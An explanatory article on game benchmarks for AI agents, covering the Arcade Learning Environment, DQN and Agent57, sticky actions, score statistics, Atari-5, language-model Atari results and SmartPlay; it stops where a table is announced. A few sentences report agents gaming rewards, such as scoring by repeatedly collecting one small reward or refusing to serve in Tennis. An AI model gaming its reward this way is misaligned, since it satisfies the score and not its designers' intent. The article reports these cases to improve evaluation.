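# Games as Tests of Language-Model Agents: Arcade Suites, SmartPlay and Its Successors, and What Their Scores Show

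## How a game becomes a test of a language-model agent

Researchers test language models by having them play games. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. A multimodal model also takes images as input. Both need other software to show them what is happening in the game and carry out the moves they choose. The model and that software together make up an agent. The game's rules determine the result, since they fix which moves are legal, when play ends and what counts as a win.

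These tests range from single-line text puzzles to full commercial video games. They are meant to measure how well a model makes long sequences of decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. A list of exam questions cannot measure this, because the answer to one question does not change the next question.

### Why researchers turned to games

Games have been part of artificial intelligence since its first decade, but for most of that time the programs were specialised players, written or trained for one game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) recall in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that most commentators concluded from the victory that if search and a massive database were enough for chess, then chess did not require intelligence.

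General game playing was an attempt to make the program, rather than its programmer, analyse the game. In 1993 Barney Pell argued for programs that could take an abstract description of a game and play it, and an international competition built on the idea began in 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the aim as a system that learns to play many different games skilfully from their rules alone. The programmer does not know the games beforehand and so cannot analyse them for the program.

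Schaul and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for measurement. They started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

Here V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. No computer can calculate K in general, and the definition doesn't account for how long an agent takes to think. Schaul and colleagues therefore replaced K with something computable (the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time), admitted only games that are certain to end, and estimated the sum by averaging the agent's results over a sample of games. People now choose the games in benchmarks instead of drawing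 them from a formula. The proposal still suits language models in one respect, because it has the game and the agent exchange strings of symbols, which language models already take as input and produce as output.

Two of the reasons they gave for choosing games are still important. The first is that a game's rules determine whether the player won, so nobody has to judge the result. A score usually reflects small differences in skill as well. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a public platform for matches between models, makes the same case, citing games' "clear, unambiguous signal of success".

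Games also offer a range of difficulty. Designers build games that people can learn by playing, so a poor player makes some progress and a good player makes much more. In a game against an opponent, the test gets harder as the opponent improves.

Games also suit tests of long sequences of decisions because a mistake can do its damage much later. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and must pick up a swimmer and surface before the air runs out. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tried a search program that could look about a third of a second ahead. In many games, the program could collect immediate rewards and avoid dying, but do little else.

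Schaul and colleagues listed speed as a further advantage, since a computer can run many games thousands of times faster than a person plays them. Tests of language-model agents have largely lost this advantage because the model is slow, even though the game still runs quickly.

### One step of play

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest current version of the procedure. It is a set of 70 small text games that come with no explanation of the rules or the goal. At each step, the game first turns its internal state into an observation, which in *DiG-bench* is a short string of characters that often fits on one line. Other tests send a screenshot or offer a choice of formats. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) shows the same grid world in five forms, including a picture, a description in sentences, and a map in typed characters on which ^ marks the agent and G the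 goal.

The harness, the software around the model, then puts the observation into a prompt. In DiG-bench, the prompt also includes a task description, the current level, the remaining lives and steps, the legal actions, and a full record of the player's observations and actions. The model reasons, if its settings allow it, and answers. The harness extracts an action from the answer (a single character in DiG-bench) and passes it to the game. The game applies the action, updates the state and score, checks whether the level or the game is over, and produces the next observation.

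By the third level of one of the games, the player has learned to turn a held letter n into a bridge with the action ".", but the barrier on this level is too wide for the bridge. By experimenting in a sandbox, the player finds that standing on the symbol ~ triples the bridge's length. By then the level can no longer be won, so the player has to use up the remaining steps, restart the level and carry the ~ to the barrier.

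Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without seeing everything. At step t the game is in a state that the agent does not see in full. In the notation of Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, the agent chooses its action on the basis of the history

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ),

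the sequence of observations o, actions a and rewards r up to the present. In practice the harness decides how much of that history reaches the model. Berseth's two standard harnesses pass on the current observation and nothing else. DiG-bench passes on all of it until the text no longer fits into the model's input, and then drops the oldest steps, which happened in 6.1% of runs. Long games often call for context compaction, in which a summary takes the place of the old history so that the model can go on playing.

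### Episodes, seeds and scores

An episode is one play of a game from its start to a win, a loss or a step limit. The limit is not a formality. Bellemare and colleagues needed one because a player in Atari Tennis can refuse to serve, and the match then never ends. (Refusing to play was in fact the best of their simple strategies in that game, since it never loses a point.)

A seed is the number that fixes an episode's random events, such as the layout of a maze. Agents given the same seed face the same episode, and changing the seed creates a new version of the same game. Berseth uses 25 fixed seeds for each of 37 tasks at each of four difficulty levels, so every agent plays the same 3,700 episodes and none ranks higher because it got easier mazes.

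The simplest result of an episode is whether the agent reached the win condition, the game state that counts as success. Wins are easy to interpret but can be too rare to tell agents apart, and some games, such as Tetris, have no final victory. Many tests therefore use a progress measure, a partial score for how far the agent got. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the furthest point an agent reaches by a fixed target for that game, multiplies by 100 and caps the result at 100. The target in Mario is 3,200 pixels, so an agent that dies after 1,600 gets 50. A score of 100 means the agent reached the target, but not necessarily that it won the game.

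Points from different games do not add up to anything, because every game counts on its own scale. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used to summarise results on 49 Atari games:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose an agent scores 30 in a game where random play gets 10 and a human player gets 60. The agent is 20 points above random play and the human is 50 above it, so the agent's normalised score is 20/50, or 0.40. On this scale, random play gets 0 and the human gets 1. An agent that does worse than random play scores below 0, and one that beats the human scores above 1. In Atari Boxing, the human reference was only 4.2 points better than random play, and DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play from the screen, got a normalised score of about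 17.

The formula's result depends on which human supplied the reference score. In Seaquest, the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues tested averaged 156 points. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the human score as 20,181.8, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 42,054.7, although both works credit their reference scores to the same 2015 study. DQN scored 5,286 and random play scored 68.4, so DQN's normalised score is 0.12 against the highest of these references, 0.26 against the middle one and about 60 against the beginner. "Human level" in a game result therefore refers to a particular person playing under particular conditions. Bellemare and colleagues also had a more general concern that people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge to the game that a program lacks.

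Some tests keep the form of the formula but change what it compares. Berseth uses the strongest available hand-written program as the baseline instead of a human, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares agents and people by the number of actions they need rather than by the points they score.

### Whether the game waits

A model may need many seconds to answer, and the game can either stop during that time (paused play) or continue (real-time play). According to *AutoPILOT* (2026), most game-playing agents and many benchmarks pause the game. *VideoGameBench* (2025) has a paused version whose stated purpose is to separate the quality of a model's reasoning from the speed of its reactions.

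Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving two models the same tasks, once with the game paused while the model responded and once with it running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a small decision model that picks from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they were paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev. In one episode of Snake, a model chose a safe turn but took 824 milliseconds to answer. The game moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had already advanced a square and the turn killed it. *Orak* (2025) reports a similar drop in the strategy game StarCraft, where models took about 20 to 99 seconds per step. At the easy level, every model had a perfect score when the game paused, but only GPT-4o kept it in real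 time.

Schaul and colleagues preferred a running clock because it naturally penalises slow thinking. That is reasonable for testing what an agent could do in a world that keeps changing while it thinks. A paused game is a better test of whether a model can plan, and a real-time score near zero is almost no evidence on that question. Because the two kinds of score measure different things, they should not be combined in one ranking.

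### Recall, the harness and the bill

Unlike the early programs in general game playing, language models have been trained on text about most of the famous games. If that text included a game's solutions or guides, a high score may reflect recall instead of decisions made during play, a problem called contamination. New random seeds help only in part, because they can change a maze's layout but a published strategy guide still applies. Using unpublished games is a stronger precaution. *VideoGameBench* includes three secret games, and Battleday and colleagues wrote 70 new games and keep 49 of them private. They found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often on the public games as on the private ones. So soon after the games' release, this mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If later models won more often on the public games than on the private ones, that would be a sign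 of contamination.

A harder problem is that a score depends on both the model and the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends reading every benchmark result as the outcome of a "model-harness pairing". In Berseth's experiments, switching from a harness that asks for an action immediately to one that asks for a short piece of reasoning first multiplied the same models' scores by three to ten. The harness can also do part of the task. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, note that a model that issues meaningful commands through a programming interface gets different support from one that has to operate a keyboard and mouse. A few lines of text in the prompt can matter even more. When Battleday and colleagues added a compact description of the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from beating 18 of the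 70 games to beating 69.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that among the leading models the harness often affects scores more than the model does. Their evidence comes from programming tasks. On one such test, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other under a shared harness, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. The harness does not always matter this much in games. On the 20 hardest games of DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 did no better inside elaborate agent software than in the plain loop. The size of the effect evidently varies with the task, which is a reason to report the harness every time, and to compare models only when they share a harness or when the test varies both model and harness.

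The other standing difficulty is cost. The harness has to call the model at every step, usually with a longer history each time, so a long episode can be too expensive to repeat. Most DiG-bench runs had a limit of $200 per game, and at that limit, running one model once on all 70 games could cost up to $14,000. Most models played each game only once. A run that hit its limit counted as a loss, so a slow or expensive model could lose a game it might otherwise have solved. Berseth can afford 3,700 episodes per agent partly because the episodes are short, with limits between 20 and 800 steps, and because the commercial models in the comparison are small.

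Schaul and colleagues expected the objection that playing many episodes of many games would take too much computing. They suggested testing on as many games as the budget allows, and giving two agents the same games when the budget is small. Sharing the games removes one source of unfairness, but luck within a game can still affect the scores, and a single episode cannot show by how much.

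## The Arcade Learning Environment: one agent, dozens of Atari games

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977. Its games became a standard test for programs that learn to play through the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues described in 2012 and published in a journal a year later. The environment uses an emulator, a program that imitates the console so that the original games run unchanged on an ordinary computer. It was designed to measure general competence, meaning whether one method could learn many different games without its designers adapting it to each. Atari games suited this aim because they vary a great deal and are hard enough to interest people. Commercial designers had also made them long before, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit a particular method.

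### One interface for every game

The agent normally sees what a player would see, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels that changes 60 times a second. It acts through a joystick with three horizontal positions, three vertical positions and a button that is either pressed or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. Every game accepts the same 18 actions, although some have no effect in many games. In Beam Rider, for example, pulling the stick down does nothing.

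The reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score, which isn't always a good guide to what the designers intended. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that in some games an agent can score well by repeatedly collecting the same small reward while ignoring what a person would consider the goal.

Learning methods have settings, such as how much a new result changes an earlier estimate. A researcher who adjusts these settings based on results from a game is partly fitting the method to that game. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 candidates. On each game, a method learned from scratch for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. The researchers repeated this 30 times. Each episode lasted at most five minutes,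 and the method acted 12 times a second.

The separate test games immediately exposed a weakness in DISCO, a method that finds and classifies the objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the new ones. Machado and colleagues found that some later researchers, instead of keeping the two groups apart, tuned on the whole suite or on each game separately, which makes a method look more general than it is.

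Even a properly tested method is general only in a limited sense. Luo and colleagues stress that reusing a learning method across games is different from training one player to play them all. In the usual Atari experiment, the method starts learning from scratch on each game, so running it on 57 games produces 57 specialised players.

### DQN, Agent57 and how much they had to play

The programs that made Atari famous use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, has a neural network that looks at the last few frames and estimates, for each action, how much reward will follow. Suppose that it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. It then moves its estimate for a towards

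r + γ · max q̃(s′, a′), taking the best next action a′

Here q̃ is the estimate from an older copy of the network, which DQN updates less often to keep learning stable, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Over many such corrections, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it. DQN also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that the same settings can work in games with very different scores.

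*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that the first DQN experiments covered seven games and that the 2015 version played better than the human reference on 29 of 49. It did worse on games where the reward came long after the action that earned it. To make their results comparable with DQN's, later researchers trained for 200 million frames per game, which Machado and colleagues equate to about 38 days of play at normal speed.

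Five years later, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human reference on all 57 games of what had become the standard set. Earlier programs had failed at two kinds of game. In Montezuma's Revenge and similar games, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, so a program that learns only from rewards has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, each missed gate adds five seconds, but the whole reward comes at the end, so the program has to work out which of its many earlier turns lost time.

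Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching situations it has not seen before. It learns 32 ways of playing that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards, and a separate controller chooses among them based on their recent scores. In Skiing, the controller soon settles on the one that gives the most weight to distant rewards. An earlier program became unstable when it gave distant rewards that much weight in every game.

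All this took an enormous amount of play. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it in Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a successor, MEME, learned much faster. In the maze game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion. The human reference for the game is about 7,100.

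### Memorised games and sticky actions

Atari games are almost perfectly repeatable because the console had no source of randomness. A game starts in the same state every time, and the same actions always lead to the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, without learning to respond to what is on the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and the score each one led to, then repeats the best so far, occasionally making a random change to find a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

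Their remedy was sticky actions. At each frame there is a probability ς that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen:

executed action = the new action with probability 1 − ς, the previous action with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25, so a new action arrives at least one frame late a quarter of the time, at least two frames late one time in 16, and at least three one time in 64. These delays barely affect a player who is watching the screen, but a memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching the game's timing. The table compares average scores after 50 million frames of learning.

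| Game | Brute, repeatable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, repeatable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version of Space Invaders, the Brute scores twice as high as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute does no better than random play, while DQN's score hardly changes.

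Researchers had tried other remedies. Some made the agent wait a random number of frames at the start, but the game was still repeatable after that, and in Freeway the wait has no effect. Others replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, which is unfair in a game such as Q\*bert, where one wrong jump takes the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a player who lets go of the joystick before reaching the edge will probably be safe. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, still scored higher than DQN.

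### Few runs and misleading averages

Researchers who test on dozens of games usually want a single number at the end. They first convert each result to a human-normalised score, and then most take the mean or the median. Both can hide a great deal, as the comparison between Agent57 and MuZero, another DeepMind program, shows:

| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (human = 100) | 4,766 | 5,662 |
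| Median | 1,933 | 2,382 |
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |
| Mean with each game capped at 100 | 100.0 | 89.9 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median scores, yet it does no better than random play in Venture. Very high scores in other games, such as more than 27,000 in Beam Rider, make up for this in the mean. The median depends only on the middle of the list, so lower scores in the weakest games would not change it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues capped each game's score at 100 because they wanted to know whether there were any games the program still could not play.

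Two training runs of the same program can also turn out very differently by chance. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that published rankings were highly vulnerable to this variation. They studied a version of the test with 26 games and only two to three hours of play per game, for which most published results came from three or five runs. They ran five well-known programs 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

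The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the program DER appeared to be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. A reliable median needed about 50 to 100 runs, and even then two sets of 100 runs of the same program could differ by 20%. Some apparent progress also came from reporting the best score during training instead of the score at the end. Agent57's published results also use the maximum during training, taken after averaging over six runs, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

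Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores from all games and runs and averages the middle half. For the eight scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 50, the mean is 6.6, almost entirely because of the 50. The interquartile mean uses only the middle four scores and is 0.5. It varies less between small samples than the median does because it averages half the scores instead of using only the one or two in the middle.

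They also recommended reporting a range to show how much the figure might change with different runs. To calculate it, a computer repeatedly draws new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, separately for each game and with repeats allowed, and works out the interquartile mean each time. The range contains the middle 95% of these results. Ten runs per game were enough for a good estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies the method to agents playing modified Atari games.

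The interquartile mean can also hide failures. MuZero fell short of the human reference on six of 57 games, about a tenth, and all six could fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the calculation drops. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level. Like capping in the Agent57 comparison, this prevents very high scores on some games from making up for failures on others.

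### A weak human reference

The human reference score is low, so beating it on all 57 games does not show mastery of Atari. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) scored human world records with the same formula. On 58 games, the median record was about 4,400% of the reference and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow's median was about 200%. Agent57's median of 1,933%, on a slightly different set of games, is less than half the record holders' median.

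*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) therefore argues for comparing a program with world records on all 57 games before calling it superhuman. Records would be a better test of that claim, but the comparison would still be imperfect because most published programs played for at most 108,000 frames, or half an hour, and a record may come from a much longer session.

In the basketball game Double Dunk, as in Boxing, the human reference score is very close to that of random play. Random play averages −18.55 and the human reference is −16.4, a difference of slightly more than the two points for one ordinary basket.

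### Atari-5: predicting 57 games from five

Testing a program on every game is expensive because it has to learn each one separately. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated that one full run of Rainbow would cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, and one of Agent57 about $110,000. Of 17 programs with published results on the full set, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind. Other researchers often tested on a few games they chose themselves.

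Aitchison and colleagues looked for the handful that would best predict the full result. They collected published scores for 62 programs, each with results on at least 40 games. Because normalised scores ranged from below zero to many thousands, they replaced each score x (with human = 100) by log₁₀(1 + x), counting negative scores as zero. They then tried every set of five eligible games. For each set they fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the median over all games, and checked it on programs they had left out of the fitting. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert:

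log₁₀(1 + predicted median) = 0.3820 B + 0.0679 D + 0.3108 N + 0.1241 P + 0.0805 Q

Each letter stands for the converted score in the game with that initial. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling a high score raises the predicted median by about 30% in Battle Zone and about 5% in Double Dunk.

The median predicted from five games is usually within about 10% of the true median. For MuZero, the prediction is 2,091 and the true median is 2,041. For Agent57, they are 1,817 and 1,975. The choice of games matters more than their number. Predictions from the seven games in the first DQN experiments have a typical error of 39%, compared with 27% for predictions from Name This Game alone. Five games are enough because many Atari games test much the same thing. For instance, a program that does well in Alien nearly always does well in Ms. Pac-Man, which has very similar rules.

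The method was less accurate when Aitchison and colleagues applied it to a paper they had not used for fitting, where its predictions were 13% to 26% too low. Most of the error disappeared when they compared the programs with one another, because all the predictions were low by a similar amount, but two of the four programs were still ranked in the wrong order. The formula also has a slight bias, so a player who scores exactly 100 in all five games gets a predicted median of 85. Aitchison and colleagues therefore advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

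Atari-5 loses the most information about hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, so a researcher who cares about those games still has to run them separately. It also shares the weakness of the median, the number it is designed to predict. Its weights come from the results of programs that mostly learned each game through long practice, so there is no reason to assume that the same five games would predict the results of a language model that has never practised any of them.

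### Language models at the joystick

Language models change what the Atari test measures, because the same trained model plays every game using a page of instructions instead of millions of frames of practice. In that respect, they come closer than DQN or Agent57 to being one agent for dozens of games.

The early results were poor. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) tested four multimodal models on seven games. At each step the model received the current frame, the two before it and its own earlier answers, then chose one action, which the game repeated for eight frames. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, a little over two minutes of play at normal speed. The models took two to seven seconds per answer, while eight frames last 0.13 seconds, so the game had to pause for each answer. Even at two to three seconds per answer, the pauses in one run added up to 33 to 50 minutes.

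The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 23.2% of the human score over four runs per game. Random play gets about 12% on the same scale. The standard formula subtracts the random-play score, and applying it to the published scores gives GPT-4o a human-normalised score of about 0.13. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than random play in five of the seven games. When the researchers asked about still images, the models could usually name the objects on the screen but were much less reliable about where the objects were relative to each other.

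*TextAtari* (2025) extended the task for language agents to 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play, but the most detailed recent results come from very short runs. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 games with ten runs of 30 seconds each. It uses paused play and allows ten actions per second of game time, and each answer contains one to ten actions. The model sees its three most recent turns and up to three earlier ones in which it scored points or lost a life.

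Fu and colleagues count 30 frames to the second, so their 30-second runs are 900 frames long, which is 15 seconds of play at the console's original 60 frames a second. The 200 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro took 27,938 model calls and cost an estimated $522, or about $2.61 per run. At the same cost per frame, one of the five-minute episodes that Bellemare and colleagues used would cost about $52.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play was near the bottom. Specialised players, each trained on a single game, were still well ahead. Fu and colleagues could obtain them for 16 of the games, and they came first in 14. Sticky actions were off for all players. This matters little for the language models, which start each run with no memory of the last, but the specialised players might have led by less with sticky actions on, because the games would have been less predictable.

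The short runs are justified. When games continued until the player ran out of lives, results varied more from run to run, and a sentence in the prompt about staying alive could change the score by changing how cautiously the model played. But short runs also limit what the test can measure. Fu and colleagues chose games whose scoring a person could understand from a 30-second clip, which excludes the long waits for a reward that made Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing so hard. AtariBench mainly tests whether a model can follow moving objects and respond to them, and barely tests long-range planning.

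Following movement also gave the models the most trouble. In a separate set of questions about game frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about visible objects but only 60% to 69% of those about movement, depending on how long it reasoned. In one game of Breakout, it described a ball moving down and to the left as moving down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 answered 86.3% of all the questions correctly with low reasoning effort and 82.3% with high.

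Including old frames in the prompt could lead to more errors. Fu and colleagues took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged where things were and asked again. The model was wrong in 11 of them with the full history in the prompt and in three with only the current frame. In another test, the harness kept the whole game in the prompt, which could exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Gemini 2.5 Flash then did nothing on almost half of its turns in the later part of Breakout, compared with fewer than 1% when it saw only the selected history.

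The weakness with movement may not last. Fu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge the other models' mistakes, after first checking it on the same questions. It answered 93% of the movement questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best of the models they had tested. It did not play the games, so how much this improvement would raise an Atari score is unknown.

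## SmartPlay: six small games scored for nine abilities

Much of language models' trouble with Atari comes from misjudging positions and movement on the screen. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presented six games entirely in text, because most language models at the time could not read images. The Atari researchers used many games to measure one general competence, whereas SmartPlay uses a few very different games to measure nine abilities separately, including planning, spatial reasoning and recovery from mistakes.

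### The six games

Two of the games are about learning from chance events. In the two-armed bandit, the agent chooses between two slot machines for 50 rounds. Each machine either pays a fixed amount or costs the same amount, with probabilities the agent doesn't know. The score is the number of times the agent chose the better machine, whether or not it paid out.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with a fixed hidden probability, and the three winning moves bring different numbers of points. A loss costs the agent the opponent's points, so the average return from playing rock is

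P(opponent plays scissors) × points for rock − P(opponent plays paper) × points for paper

The agent is given the points but has to estimate the probabilities from earlier rounds. The score is the number of rounds in which it chose the best move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves three disks of different sizes from one rod to another, with a third rod to help. It may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes seven moves, and the score is the number of disks on the goal rod.

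Messenger tests reading as much as movement. The agent has to bring a message to a goal without meeting an enemy, but the manual describes all three in roundabout language. In one example, the manual mentions "a restricted document that is a robot" and calls a whale the main objective. The game then reports an airplane, a fish and a robot nearby. The agent has to infer that it should go to the robot first and then to the fish. It receives a reward of 1 for succeeding and −1 for meeting the enemy.

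Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, coal and iron. The agent also has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. SmartPlay includes Minecraft only in a reduced form, in which the agent walks around looking for a type of landscape, such as a forest. A hand-written program carries out the movements, and the model gets lines of text such as "wood, 4.24 blocks away, to north-west" instead of a picture.

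Wu and colleagues fixed the conditions for each game:

| Game | Contents of the manual | Past steps shown | Step limit | Actions | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | background | 50 | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | background, rules | 50 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Tower of Hanoi | background, rules, examples | 30 | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Messenger | background, rules, advice | 2 | 4 to 128 | 5 | 100 |
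| Crafter | background, rules, advice | 5 | 10,000 | 17 | 10 |
| Minecraft | objective | 2 | 200 | 4 | 20 |

At each step, the harness gives the model the manual, the recent history, the current observation and the question "What is the next action to take, let's think step by step." It then prompts the model to choose an action from the list and write it exactly, so every step takes two model calls.

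The history limit matters most in Crafter. Its manual omits the fact that a crafting table takes two pieces of wood. GPT-4 consistently tried to build one with a single piece, failed, and then succeeded with two. It learned from the mistake, but the prompt includes only five past steps, so the record of what it learned soon drops out. Wu and colleagues let later researchers include more history if they report the change.

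### The results of 2023

Wu and colleagues rescaled each score so that the human reference is 1, but they put 0 at the lowest possible score instead of at random play:

score = (raw score − lowest possible score) / (human score − lowest possible score)

(The formula printed in the SmartPlay appendix has the wrong numerator, but the published scores fit this version.) Random play therefore scores well above zero. A player who picks slot machines at random chooses the better one in 25 of 50 rounds on average. The human average is 45, so random play scores 25/45, or 0.56. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* that random play in the Tower of Hanoi puts an average of 0.9 of the three disks on the goal rod, which would score 0.30.

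| Game | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-0314 | text-davinci-003 | Claude | Llama-2-13b | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Messenger, level 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.12 | – |
| Messenger, level 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.13 | – |
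| Crafter | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | – |
| Minecraft | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | – |

The two versions of GPT-4 came close to the human reference on the small games but stayed far below it in Crafter and Minecraft. The gap between GPT-4 and the other models widens if scores are rescaled so that random play counts as 0. In rock-paper-scissors, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, then drops from 0.40 to about 0.01, while GPT-4-0613 still gets 0.86. Llama-2-13b did slightly worse than random play in both games of chance.

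The oddest figure is text-davinci-003's score of 1.04 on bandits. It chose the better machine in 46.9 rounds on average, about two more than the people did. The same model did no better than guessing at rock-paper-scissors, so it is unlikely to be unusually good at learning from chance events. The human figure comes from nine games, three by each of three people who knew the games well, including some of the researchers. An unlucky run of early payouts can lead a player to choose the worse machine for several rounds, so a difference of two rounds could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues give no range for either figure. In Hanoi, Crafter and Minecraft, the human reference comes from only three games.

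In Minecraft, even the ranking of the models is uncertain. Each episode either succeeds or fails, and a model that succeeds half the time would score between 0.30 and 0.70 in about 96% of 20-episode tests. All eight models scored between 0.43 and 0.61, and Llama-2-13b tied with GPT-4-0613. Wu and colleagues conclude that 3D spatial reasoning is about equally hard for all of them, but the scores would look much the same if success depended mainly on whether the right landscape happened to be nearby. The published results don't include a score for random walking, which would help distinguish these explanations.

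Crafter separated the models much more clearly. GPT-4-0314 scored 0.32, and the best model after GPT-4 scored only 0.07. At every step, the game adds the number of achievements unlocked so far to the score, so a player with ten achievements who survives another 100 steps gains 1,000 points without doing anything new. Because the score combines progress with survival, 0.32 does not mean that GPT-4-0314 unlocked a third as many achievements as the human players. The humans averaged 2,680 points. Holding a single achievement for most of the 10,000 steps would earn more than that, so their games must have ended long before the limit. The human baseline therefore represents a fairly short game by an experienced player rather than mastery of Crafter.

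### Nine abilities from six scores

To turn game scores into ability scores, Wu and colleagues rated how strongly each game demands each ability. Most ratings run from 1 to 3, though text understanding and learning from interactions go up to 4. For planning, 1 means planning fewer than five steps, 2 means five or more, and 3 means pursuing several goals at once. The ability score is the average of the game scores s, weighted by the ratings d:

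ability score = Σ d·s / Σ d, summed over the games

For GPT-4-0613 on planning, with the games in the order bandits, rock-paper-scissors, Hanoi, Messenger level 2, Crafter and Minecraft, this gives

(1×1.00 + 1×0.91 + 3×0.83 + 2×0.93 + 3×0.26 + 1×0.61) / (1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 7.65 / 11 ≈ 0.70

The same calculation for all nine abilities gives the last column below.

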